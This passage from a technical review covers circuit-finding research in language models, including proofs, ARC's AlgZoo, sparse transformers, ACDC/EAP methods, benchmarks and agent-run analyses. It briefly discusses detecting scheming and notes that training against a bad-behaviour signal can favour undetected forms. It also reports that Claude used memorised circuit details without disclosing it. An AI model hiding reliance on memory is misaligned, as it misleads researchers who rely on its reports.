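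The simplest proof uses none of this explanation and runs a model on all of its nearly 17 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but would be infeasible for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs. A second proof uses the fact that the head's attention and copying can be analysed separately, and that the order of the numbers hardly matters, so it needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). The shortest proofs rely on the whole explanation.

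| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check simplified sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof's guarantee is much weaker, even though the models' mechanism is very clean. In the matrix that controls attention, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The rest of the matrix is small and has no structure that Gross and colleagues could describe. It does little harm in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where these small errors combine in the worst possible way, and that worst case grows quickly as errors pass from one part of the model to the next. Some of the short proofs the team tried guaranteed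 an accuracy of almost zero.

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, regardless of how researchers found it. So far, this has been demanding even for a network with one attention head.

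### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, asks for something weaker than a proof. In ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, explaining a model means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. The estimate may be wrong, but it can't come from running the model on examples and counting the mistakes. For a model that chooses among ten options, a very crude estimate would be 10%.

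ARC grades these estimates in two ways. The practical test is whether an estimate is at least as close to the model's true accuracy as the result of testing the model on random inputs, given the same amount of computation. The stricter test, surprise accounting, defines full understanding. It adds up, in bits, every fact about the weights that had to be checked for the explanation and could have turned out otherwise, plus whatever is still surprising about the accuracy afterwards. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model, which rules out an explanation that amounts to a long list of coincidences.

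The models ARC has studied most take in a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons:

h(t+1) = ReLU(W·h(t) + v·x(t))

Here *h* holds the neuron values, *x*(t) is the current number, *W* and *v* are learned weights, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. An output matrix converts the final *h* into a score for each position.

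The smallest model ARC describes in detail has two neurons and 10 parameters, and takes two numbers as input. It makes about one mistake in 13,000. Because of the ReLUs, the difference between its two output scores is a weighted difference of the inputs, a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different weights in each of six regions of the input space. In four regions, checking which weight is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. The line where the inputs are equal runs through the other two, so the two weights there have to match almost exactly. They match to about 1 part in 2,048, and the small mismatch accounts for the mistakes.

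The total is about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for comparing weights in the first four regions, and 22 for the two near-matches. ARC thinks training plausibly used about that many bits of optimisation, so it counts the model as fully understood. The analysis also led to a handmade version that is never wrong.

The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has four neurons and 32 parameters. Even this model had too many regions to check one at a time, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to reduce the number of checks.

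The next model they worked hard on has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They understand parts of it. One neuron roughly holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. A third holds how far the latest number falls short of the maximum so far, and two more make the same comparison with a maximum that leaves out one recent number. The researchers extended this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained model's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers couldn't match them to neurons in the handmade network. They also couldn't work out how the errors in their approximations add up. They have no estimate of the model's accuracy that is competitive with sampling, and have made finding one a public challenge.

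Readers made some progress in the comments. One described four of the 16 neurons quite accurately in terms of the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged the model, and that the model's internal state moves in a spiral whose angle encodes position. Someone asked whether that reader could derive these relationships from the weights instead of observing them. The reader then found that the neurons activate in a fairly stable pattern, so many of the network's steps can be collapsed into a single linear one, but was unsure whether this met the brief. Neither reader posted an estimate that matched sampling.

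By the standards of most circuit research, these readers and ARC have explained a good deal of the 432-parameter model. They have found features, assigned roles to neurons and used the resulting ideas to build a working network. ARC's standard is much stricter because it also requires explaining the errors, and it may be stricter than most uses of interpretability need. But large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC argues that fully understanding a language model will in practice require understanding models like these first.

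### Training a model to be easier to explain

The remaining option is to change the model. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Each neuron in these models reads from and writes to only a few entries of the residual stream, rather than the whole stream as in an ordinary transformer. This makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

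The models are similar in design to GPT-2 and were trained only on Python code. Training starts with dense weights. After each step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks steadily over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of activations to be non-zero at once.

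They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To isolate the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one place where a block reads from or writes to the stream, so it is much smaller than a head. An optimiser adjusted the switches to keep both the model's error on the task and the number of active nodes low. Switched-off nodes stayed at their average values over all the training text. This is stricter than using the average Wang and colleagues chose, which came from sentences on the same template and so preserved everything those sentences had in common.

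Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. They were also necessary for the task, since removing only their nodes severely damaged performance.

The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's four main parts together have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 the circuit uses.

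A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and chooses two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the extra text dilutes the average, and that stray opening brackets in an earlier comment would make it choose two brackets when one is correct. Both predictions held for the complete model, and the first also held for dense models of similar ability. These results are better evidence than a faithfulness score, because the predictions concerned inputs outside the original task and could easily have been wrong.

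The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, and the researchers describe its nodes as only partly interpretable. Even in sparse models, concepts in the more complex tasks are spread over several nodes that also do other things.

The circuits don't pass causal scrubbing either. That test requires any two activations with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable, which was true for only some tasks. In the bracket circuit, for instance, the strength of a signal matters as well as whether it is on. Causal scrubbing also requires the model to keep working when the nodes outside the circuit take any of their normal values. Gao and colleagues set those nodes to their averages, having found in early trials that the requirement was much harder to meet with random values. They had also tried patching between pairs of similar prompts, which gave better scores but worse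 circuits. Both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies it.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, mainly because AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. For a given size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger models do better on both counts, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect models of this kind ever to match the ability of frontier models.

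A clear explanation of a new model doesn't explain the models people already use. A sparse model and a dense one could use different methods to close a string, for example. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that the two kinds of model are alike. Both predict the same tokens poorly, and both have trouble with long lists. Gao and colleagues also tried to link the two more directly by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark into the one for a single mark and translated the change across, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Steering the dense model in this way shows that the two models represent a concept in compatible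 ways, but not that they use the same circuit.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. This is a step from explaining chosen tasks towards explaining a whole model, though only a model trained for that purpose.

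### The argument over full understanding

In December 2025 Leo Gao, who led the sparse-model study, defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Other researchers, notably a team at Google DeepMind, had turned to more pragmatic aims. Gao compares interpretability to a debugger. A programmer can find a fault by printing a few values at a time, but each experiment reveals little, while a debugger often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Such an understanding would help most with questions that a model's outside behaviour can't settle, such as whether it is scheming. Gao also argues that advanced AI will probably differ a great deal from today's models, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to see when it will stop working.

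Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from its description, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and see how much performance remains. He admits that the strongest tests devised so far give every existing technique a score of "precisely zero", so researchers have to use weaker ones. He thinks this leaves plenty of room to improve but also creates a bad incentive, because a result that passes a stricter test can look no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

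His main evidence of progress is that the name circuit had over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, even with the MLPs left out, whereas the sparse circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. In a footnote he concedes that the comparison is awkward because his team built new models to be interpretable, but he guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. The 16-fold reduction is a fairer measure because it comes from comparing sparse and dense models on the same tasks.

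The first commenter asked what full understanding would mean. The commenter thought it unattainable if it meant that a person could answer any question about a model, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no one can hold it all. The person might look up the relevant detail for each question, but to be certain of an answer, they would still need to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model overturns it. Gao could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods. The commenter had once been more hopeful about that goal, but thought self-repair and negative heads made it hard to reach in practice, and wondered why anyone would still call it ambitious.

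Backup name movers take over from ablated heads, an effect called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found it across the full range of training text, even when researchers removed only one head. Perhaps 30% of it came from the step that rescales the residual stream. Some also came from neurons that normally erase a head's output, and these neurons differed between prompts. An explanation listing every backup would therefore be long and would change from prompt to prompt.

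For existing models, the evidence favours the commenter. The short proofs were so weak because they had to rule out hidden structure, and ARC failed even on the 432-parameter model because of the part that remained unexplained. The sparse models don't resolve the objection, since their circuits also fail causal scrubbing, but they show that training can greatly reduce the amount left to explain. Gao himself says that full understanding may be impossible, but defends pursuing it as a bet because success would be very valuable. The commenter wanted such work to continue as part of a wider range of research and suspected that the two might not disagree much about what to do.

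Another reply defended the ambitious approach by arguing that training against a simple internal signal of bad behaviour encourages forms of the behaviour that the signal doesn't detect. A deeper explanation might let developers find and fix the cause. A mathematician suggested that researchers might be able to explain a model on every small region of its inputs and still have no single explanation that holds for all of them, a possibility neither side had considered.

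## Finding circuits automatically across many tasks

Conmy and colleagues wrote ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a program that automates the patching step of circuit research. Later methods do roughly the same job with a tiny fraction of the computation, so a researcher with a suitable dataset can now get a candidate circuit for almost any simple task. It is less clear how far these candidates can be trusted.

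### ACDC

ACDC treats a model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge stands for one node's contribution to a later node's input. Because all blocks share the residual stream, each node has an edge to every later node. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs but about 32,000 edges, counting a head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs.

The researcher supplies prompts that produce the behaviour, matching prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. The program then works backwards:

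1. Start with the whole graph, at the output.
2. Pick an edge that enters the current node. Replace the activation it carries with the one from the matching prompt, and run the model.
3. Measure how far the predictions are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the divergence rises by less than τ, delete the edge for good.
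4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move back to the next node, and stop at the input.

With *G* for the full model and *H* for what remains of the graph, an edge *e* goes if

D(G‖H∖e) − D(G‖H) < τ

Deleted edges stay patched during all later tests, so the result can depend on the order in which the program tests the edges.

Conmy and colleagues checked ACDC's results against the hand-made circuits. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which the human researchers had found, and these edges covered all five types of component in the hand-made circuit. On the name task, ACDC used a coarser graph and took eight minutes on one GPU. It kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the hand-made circuit.

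However, it missed the negative name movers. At a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and found them, along with several heads that are not in the hand-made circuit. With the goal of preserving the logit difference instead of the whole distribution, ACDC did not find them at any threshold. This failure is predictable because removing a head that lowers the right name's score counts as an improvement.

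The choice of measure also had a large effect on other results. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separated edges inside the hand-made circuits from edges outside them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.5. ACDC scored 0.87 on the name task and 0.85 on greater-than with the KL divergence, but 0.59 and 0.46 with each task's own measure. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC found the exact circuit when it set activations to zero, but did badly when it patched in activations from other inputs.

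Redundancy causes a different problem. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, ACDC deletes the first one it tests, because the second can still produce the answer, and then keeps the second. Backup name movers are a less clear-cut example of this redundancy.

Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the hand-made circuits used for comparison. For example, in a circuit for completing Python documentation, ACDC kept an attention head that was missing from the original hand-made version. The circuit's discoverers later added that head to improve performance.

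### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC is slow because each test needs another run of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching every edge from a single gradient calculation. For an edge from node *u* to node *v*, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ is the output of *u* on the ordinary prompt and z′ᵤ is its output on the matching prompt. *L* is a loss, such as the negative logit difference, and ∇ᵥL is its gradient with respect to the input to *v*. Multiplying the difference between the two outputs by this gradient gives the change in loss that patching would cause if the gradient stayed constant between them. One backward pass produces the gradients for all the nodes, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.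 The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

EAP agreed with the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, even though EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC performs exactly. The approximation was poor on the documentation task, where EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of patching. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), EAP succeeds because ranking the edges correctly matters more than estimating the size of each effect.

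The approximation fails worst when the gradient is zero at the starting point. Suppose the loss is 0 whenever an activation is above 1, and rises by 2 for every unit the activation falls below 1. The activation is 2 on the ordinary prompt and 0 on the matching one, so patching raises the loss by 2. But the loss is flat around an activation of 2, so the gradient there is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of zero. For the same reason, EAP can't use the KL divergence as its loss. The divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been patched, so every gradient there is zero.

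Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrowed a remedy called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The score for their version, EAP-IG, is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

where *x* and *x*′ are the token vectors of the ordinary and matching prompts, and *k* runs from 1 to *m*. With *m* = 5, and assuming the activation moves in a straight line along with the input, the example above has gradients of −2 at 0.4 and 0.8 and zero at 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Their average is −0.8. Multiplied by the change in activation, −2, this gives a score of 1.6, much closer to the true effect of 2.

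The difference matters on real tasks. Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six of them in GPT-2 small. In one, the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP gave too low a score to an essential edge, the one from the token vectors to the first MLP, and left many heads with no input. After the researchers removed those heads, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty. On a task about categories (diamonds are gems), EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while EAP's was only half as faithful.

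EAP-IG doesn't always match real patching. On the name task, using the logit difference, circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG's estimates also aren't consistently more accurate than EAP's across all edges. Its advantage over EAP seems to come from ranking the few dozen most important edges better.

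### What a hundred tasks would cost

Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Patching each one separately takes that many forward passes, plus one on each kind of prompt to record the activations. EAP needs three passes. EAP-IG with five steps needs about twelve, two to record activations and then a forward and a backward pass at each step. The number of passes ACDC needs varies with the task. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, ran it on ten behaviours and counted between 3,401 and 19,940 passes for each.

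| Method | One task | A hundred tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every edge separately | 32,493 | 3.2 million |
| ACDC | 3,401 to 19,940 | 340,000 to 2 million |
| EAP | 3 | 300 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 12 | 1,200 |

A pass here means one run on a batch of prompts, so larger datasets multiply the number of passes in every row. A backward pass takes more compute than a forward one, but far too little to close the gap. The gap also widens with model size, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Llama-3.1 8B has around a million edges, and each pass through it takes far more compute than a pass through GPT-2 small.

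Other methods learn which parts to keep by giving each edge or component a number that sets the mix between its ordinary activation and its patched one. They train these numbers to preserve the model's predictions while turning off as many parts as possible. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, one such method, edge pruning, found circuits in GPT-2 with less than half the edges of equally faithful circuits from ACDC or EAP, and also ran on a 13-billion-parameter model.

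Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, learned which whole blocks, heads and single neurons to keep, all at once. On the name task, their circuit dropped half of GPT-2's MLP blocks and about three-quarters of its heads, and still chose the right name 96% of the time. Edge pruning had dropped 43% of the heads and no MLP blocks. But the smaller circuit matched the full model's predictions less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.47, compared with 0.17 for edge pruning. Node pruning's training also rewarded right answers directly, so the circuit could have learned to do the task well in a slightly different way from the full model.

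### A common benchmark

By 2025 there were many search methods, but researchers had mostly tested each one on tasks and measures they chose themselves. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare them. It uses the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and every prompt comes with a fixed matching prompt for patching.

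The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a model *N* as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything patched. A score of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does. Since a method can return a circuit of any size, Mueller and colleagues measured *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarised the curve in two ways:

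CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here *k* is the share of edges in the circuit. CPR measures how well the circuit does the task, so higher is better. CMD measures the distance from the model's actual behaviour, so lower is better. A circuit with *f* = 1.3 improves CPR but worsens CMD.

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG did best on average on both measures. The table shows some of the CMD scores. The last column is for a model trained to implement a known circuit. It shows how well each method separated that circuit's edges from the model's other edges, with 1 as a perfect score.

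| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| A learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Attribution for whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Real patching, which the gradient methods only approximate, did worse than random on the one model whose circuit is known for certain. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may partly explain the result. It also tests each edge with all the others intact, which may not predict what happens when thousands are removed at once. The learned mask considers many edges together, but it wasn't the best method overall either.

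A method could get a low CMD score and still be poor at finding a circuit small enough for a person to study. The integral gives equal weight to every percentage point of circuit size, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges account for only a hundredth of it. Most of the score comes from circuits with more than 10% of the edges, which in GPT-2 small means more than 3,000 edges.

The two measures can also favour different methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the benchmark. One team raised CPR on the name task in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43 by averaging the scores of four methods. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1, so these circuits greatly exaggerate the model's preference. Another team got strong CMD scores by discarding edges that helped on some samples of the data and hurt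 on others. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a method that accounts for interactions between components. Its closeness to the model (1 − CMD), summed over twelve combinations of model and task, was 9.1, compared with 1.0 for a rival method that had a higher CPR.

EAP-IG is still a common starting point. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package that includes ACDC and many variants of attribution patching, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

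### Learning how to search

All of these methods start over for each new task. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train one search policy, MechRL, that could carry over to new behaviours. For each behaviour, EAP-IG first selects 3,000 candidate edges in GPT-2 small. The policy then repeatedly chooses to remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all remaining edges that leave one component, or stop. After each removal, the program runs the model once. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

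Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours, four versions each of the name, greater-than and Python documentation tasks, then froze it and applied it to seven others. It did best on choosing a pronoun to fit a name, where a circuit of 628 edges scored 0.997 for faithfulness (here based on the KL divergence). On a simple syllogism it kept 1,175 edges and scored only 0.826. Eighty rounds of further training on each new behaviour brought the scores to between 0.89 and 0.995, with circuits of 290 to 700 edges. Policies trained from scratch on the same behaviours for more than twice as long kept a median of 1.65 times as many edges, which suggests the original policy had learned something general about pruning.

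For six of the new behaviours, the circuits contained most or all of the components that earlier researchers had named, such as 11 of 12 for verb agreement. This test is not very demanding, because the circuits have hundreds of edges among only 156 heads and MLPs. Between 30 and 50% of the edges the policy kept would have been left out of a circuit of the same size chosen by EAP-IG score, and deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours tested. This is better evidence that the policy does more than copy EAP-IG's ranking.

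MechRL is less practical than the older methods, as Khadka says. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of ten behaviours. On the pronoun task, its circuit had 67 edges and MechRL's had 390. MechRL's original training takes about 600,000 passes. Each behaviour then takes about 2,500 passes to run the policy, plus about 40,000 if the policy is trained further. A hundred new tasks would take some 850,000 passes without further training, which is within ACDC's range, and nearly 4.9 million with it, which is more than patching every edge separately would take. The policy also depends on the 3,000 candidate edges. Khadka had to leave out the continuation of repeated sequences because a faithful circuit for it in GPT-2 small needed about 16,000 candidates.

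### One task, several circuits

Every method so far returns one circuit for one dataset, usually after averaging each edge's importance over all the examples. If the model uses different mechanisms for different examples, the average will combine them.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and has to say what box D contains. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of edges:

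| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits hardly work on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for it. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit's faithfulness alone would not have revealed that it combined two mechanisms.

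Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter, and found a circuit for each version in up to three models. They tested 136 pairs of versions to see whether each version's circuit stayed faithful on the other, allowing for sampling noise.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
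|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first item but only 0.27 when it was about the eighth.

The totals depend heavily on entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, since one version may use everything the other does and a bit more. The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. Their circuits shared a median of 45% of their combined edges, compared with about 55% for the other pairs, which is a fairly small difference in structure given the large difference in behaviour.

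Rai and colleagues propose to fix this by sorting the examples before looking for circuits. Their program scores every edge on each example separately, groups examples with similar scores, and runs an ordinary circuit search on each group. It separated different tasks cleanly. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, it put all the name examples and 87 to 99% of the entity-binding examples into groups dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random assignment. But the researchers set the number of groups themselves, and for the remaining pairs the program's circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. As they suggest, the groups are best treated as guesses about where mechanisms differ.

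In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate circuit from each prompt instead of averaging. On the name task, these circuits fell into well-defined clusters, and the same heads received different signals in different clusters. Rai and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that arithmetic relies on a collection of rules of thumb, and that entity binding relies on three interacting mechanisms where a previous study had found one circuit.

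*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) raises a harder problem, because its circuits perform the same task rather than different versions of it. It reports two subgraphs that both choose the right name every time but share only 4.1% of their combined parts. This result is hard to reconcile with the assumption, common in circuit research, that a function has one mechanism, or nearly one.

The model may not normally use both subgraphs. Backup heads show that some parts of a model do a job only when others are missing, and a search that patches away most of the model may well select such parts. A search can also construct a circuit that the model doesn't have. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of a trained model and tested whether several search methods could reproduce the original model's predictions from parts of the scrambled one. The methods did much better on the intact model, but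 an early mask-learning method made some progress on the scrambled one too. A subgraph that gets the right answers is therefore weak evidence about how the full model gets them, especially when the search optimised for right answers.

Even for a single mechanism, the circuit that a method finds depends on the threshold, the measure, the direction of patching and the data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* observes that papers still usually report the circuit as one fixed object. Publishing the scores for all edges, as Hanna and colleagues recommend, would at least show readers how many edges scored just above the threshold.

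### Parts without roles

These programs output a list of components and the connections between them, often with a score for each connection. For the name task, the list might include the S-inhibition heads and their connections to the name movers, but not the fact that those heads mainly pass on which position the name movers should avoid.

A list can also hide a component's separate jobs when its units are too coarse. In the circuit for Python documentation, one head does different jobs at two positions in the prompt. The human researchers could tell the jobs apart because they examined each position separately. ACDC ran on a graph that combined the positions, so its output included the head but didn't show that it had two jobs.

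In another study, researchers used ACDC to find out how GPT-2 small chooses "he" or "she" to finish a sentence such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". The program found a route they might otherwise have missed, in which information about the name passes through the word "is". The researchers still had to inspect attention patterns and run more patching experiments themselves to work out what the heads along that route were doing.

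## Having language-model agents explain a circuit's parts

In 2026 two groups had agents work out what a circuit's components do. Agents are language models that can run experiments, read the results and choose what to try next. If they can do this reliably, automation could provide depth as well as breadth. Both groups got many sensible descriptions, but it was harder to tell whether the agents had based them on the experiments or on memory and guesswork.

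### An agent with four tools

Haklay and colleagues built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent gets 20 prompts for a task and a list of the components in a known circuit, and it studies one component at a time. It has four tools. One numbers the tokens in a prompt, and another shows where a head attends. The third, the logit lens, passes a component's output through the model's final matrix to show which tokens the output makes more likely. The fourth runs activation patching, and the agent can write its own prompt pairs for it.

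The agent starts with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten of the prompts. In each round, it interprets the latest results, lists three to five hypotheses and chooses new experiments, stating the purpose of each. Once it settles on one hypothesis, it writes a final description. On average this took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then uses the descriptions to group components by function, without running more experiments.

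In one run, the agent studied head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the three name mover heads. It saw that the head attends mostly to the person who isn't giving and raises the score of that person's name. It tried sentences with other verbs, with the names swapped and with three people, and concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action. In the hand-made account, the head only copies the name it attends to, and the S-inhibition heads steer its attention away from the subject. The agent studied the head on its own and mistook the effect of the S-inhibition heads for part of the head's own function.

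Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's results with six published circuits:

| Model | Task | Published groups | Heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names (without backup heads) | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-2 small | Acronyms | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-2 medium | Colours of objects | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | Names | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| LLaMA-7B | Entity tracking | 4 | 64 | 0 |

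Another language model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to the closest published one for that circuit, and the researchers counted how often it picked the right group. The agent did fairly well but usually fell short of full agreement. A much simpler system did about as well. It ran a fixed set of experiments with the same tools and gave Claude all the results at once, with no chance to run follow-up experiments.

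The scoring may partly explain the tie. The judge only chooses among two to seven published descriptions, so a rough description from the agent can be enough. For example, the greater-than circuit has two published descriptions, one covering all the heads and the other all the MLPs. The scoring also gives no credit for follow-up experiments, which Haklay and colleagues consider a key advantage of the agent.

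### Problems with published answers

Some of the disagreements came from weaknesses in the published descriptions. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent didn't consistently find that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages from a large text collection and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is probably far more often than chance, so the label has some basis.

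The entity-tracking circuit identifies which object is in which box. The original study described 40 of its heads as fetching the right object. When Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples, only 12 attended most strongly to the right object more than half the time, and head 14.13 did so only 2% of the time. An agent graded against the original study's description could therefore lose marks for describing such a head accurately.

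Memorization is a more serious problem. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the name circuit without tools or web access, it explained how the circuit works and listed heads by number. The list included every name mover, S-inhibition, previous token, induction and duplicate token head, and its only mistake in those classes was two extra duplicate token heads. GPT-5, which did the scoring, also recalled parts of the circuit.

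This would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis Claude didn't mention that it recognised the task, most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, and it still got some heads wrong. Guesswork can also raise scores. Claude said it didn't know the entity-tracking circuit, but from one example sentence it outlined a method much like the published one. Researchers have studied only a few tasks in this much detail, so an informed guess is often close.

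To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before the agent saw them:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

For a head's attention weights, shuffling means assigning the same weights to random tokens. The agent receives the real results at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. On the name task, the agent's and the single-pass system's scores changed little until α passed 0.7, then fell substantially. A system working purely from memory would have kept its score, so the experimental results do affect the scores.

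The lack of change at lower noise levels is harder to interpret. At α = 0.7, an attention weight of 0.8 on the right name shrinks to about 0.24, while the token that receives the 0.8 in the shuffle ends up with at least 0.56. The agent might still find the pattern by comparing many sentences, or it might recognise the circuit from a small clue and remember the rest.

### Swapping heads

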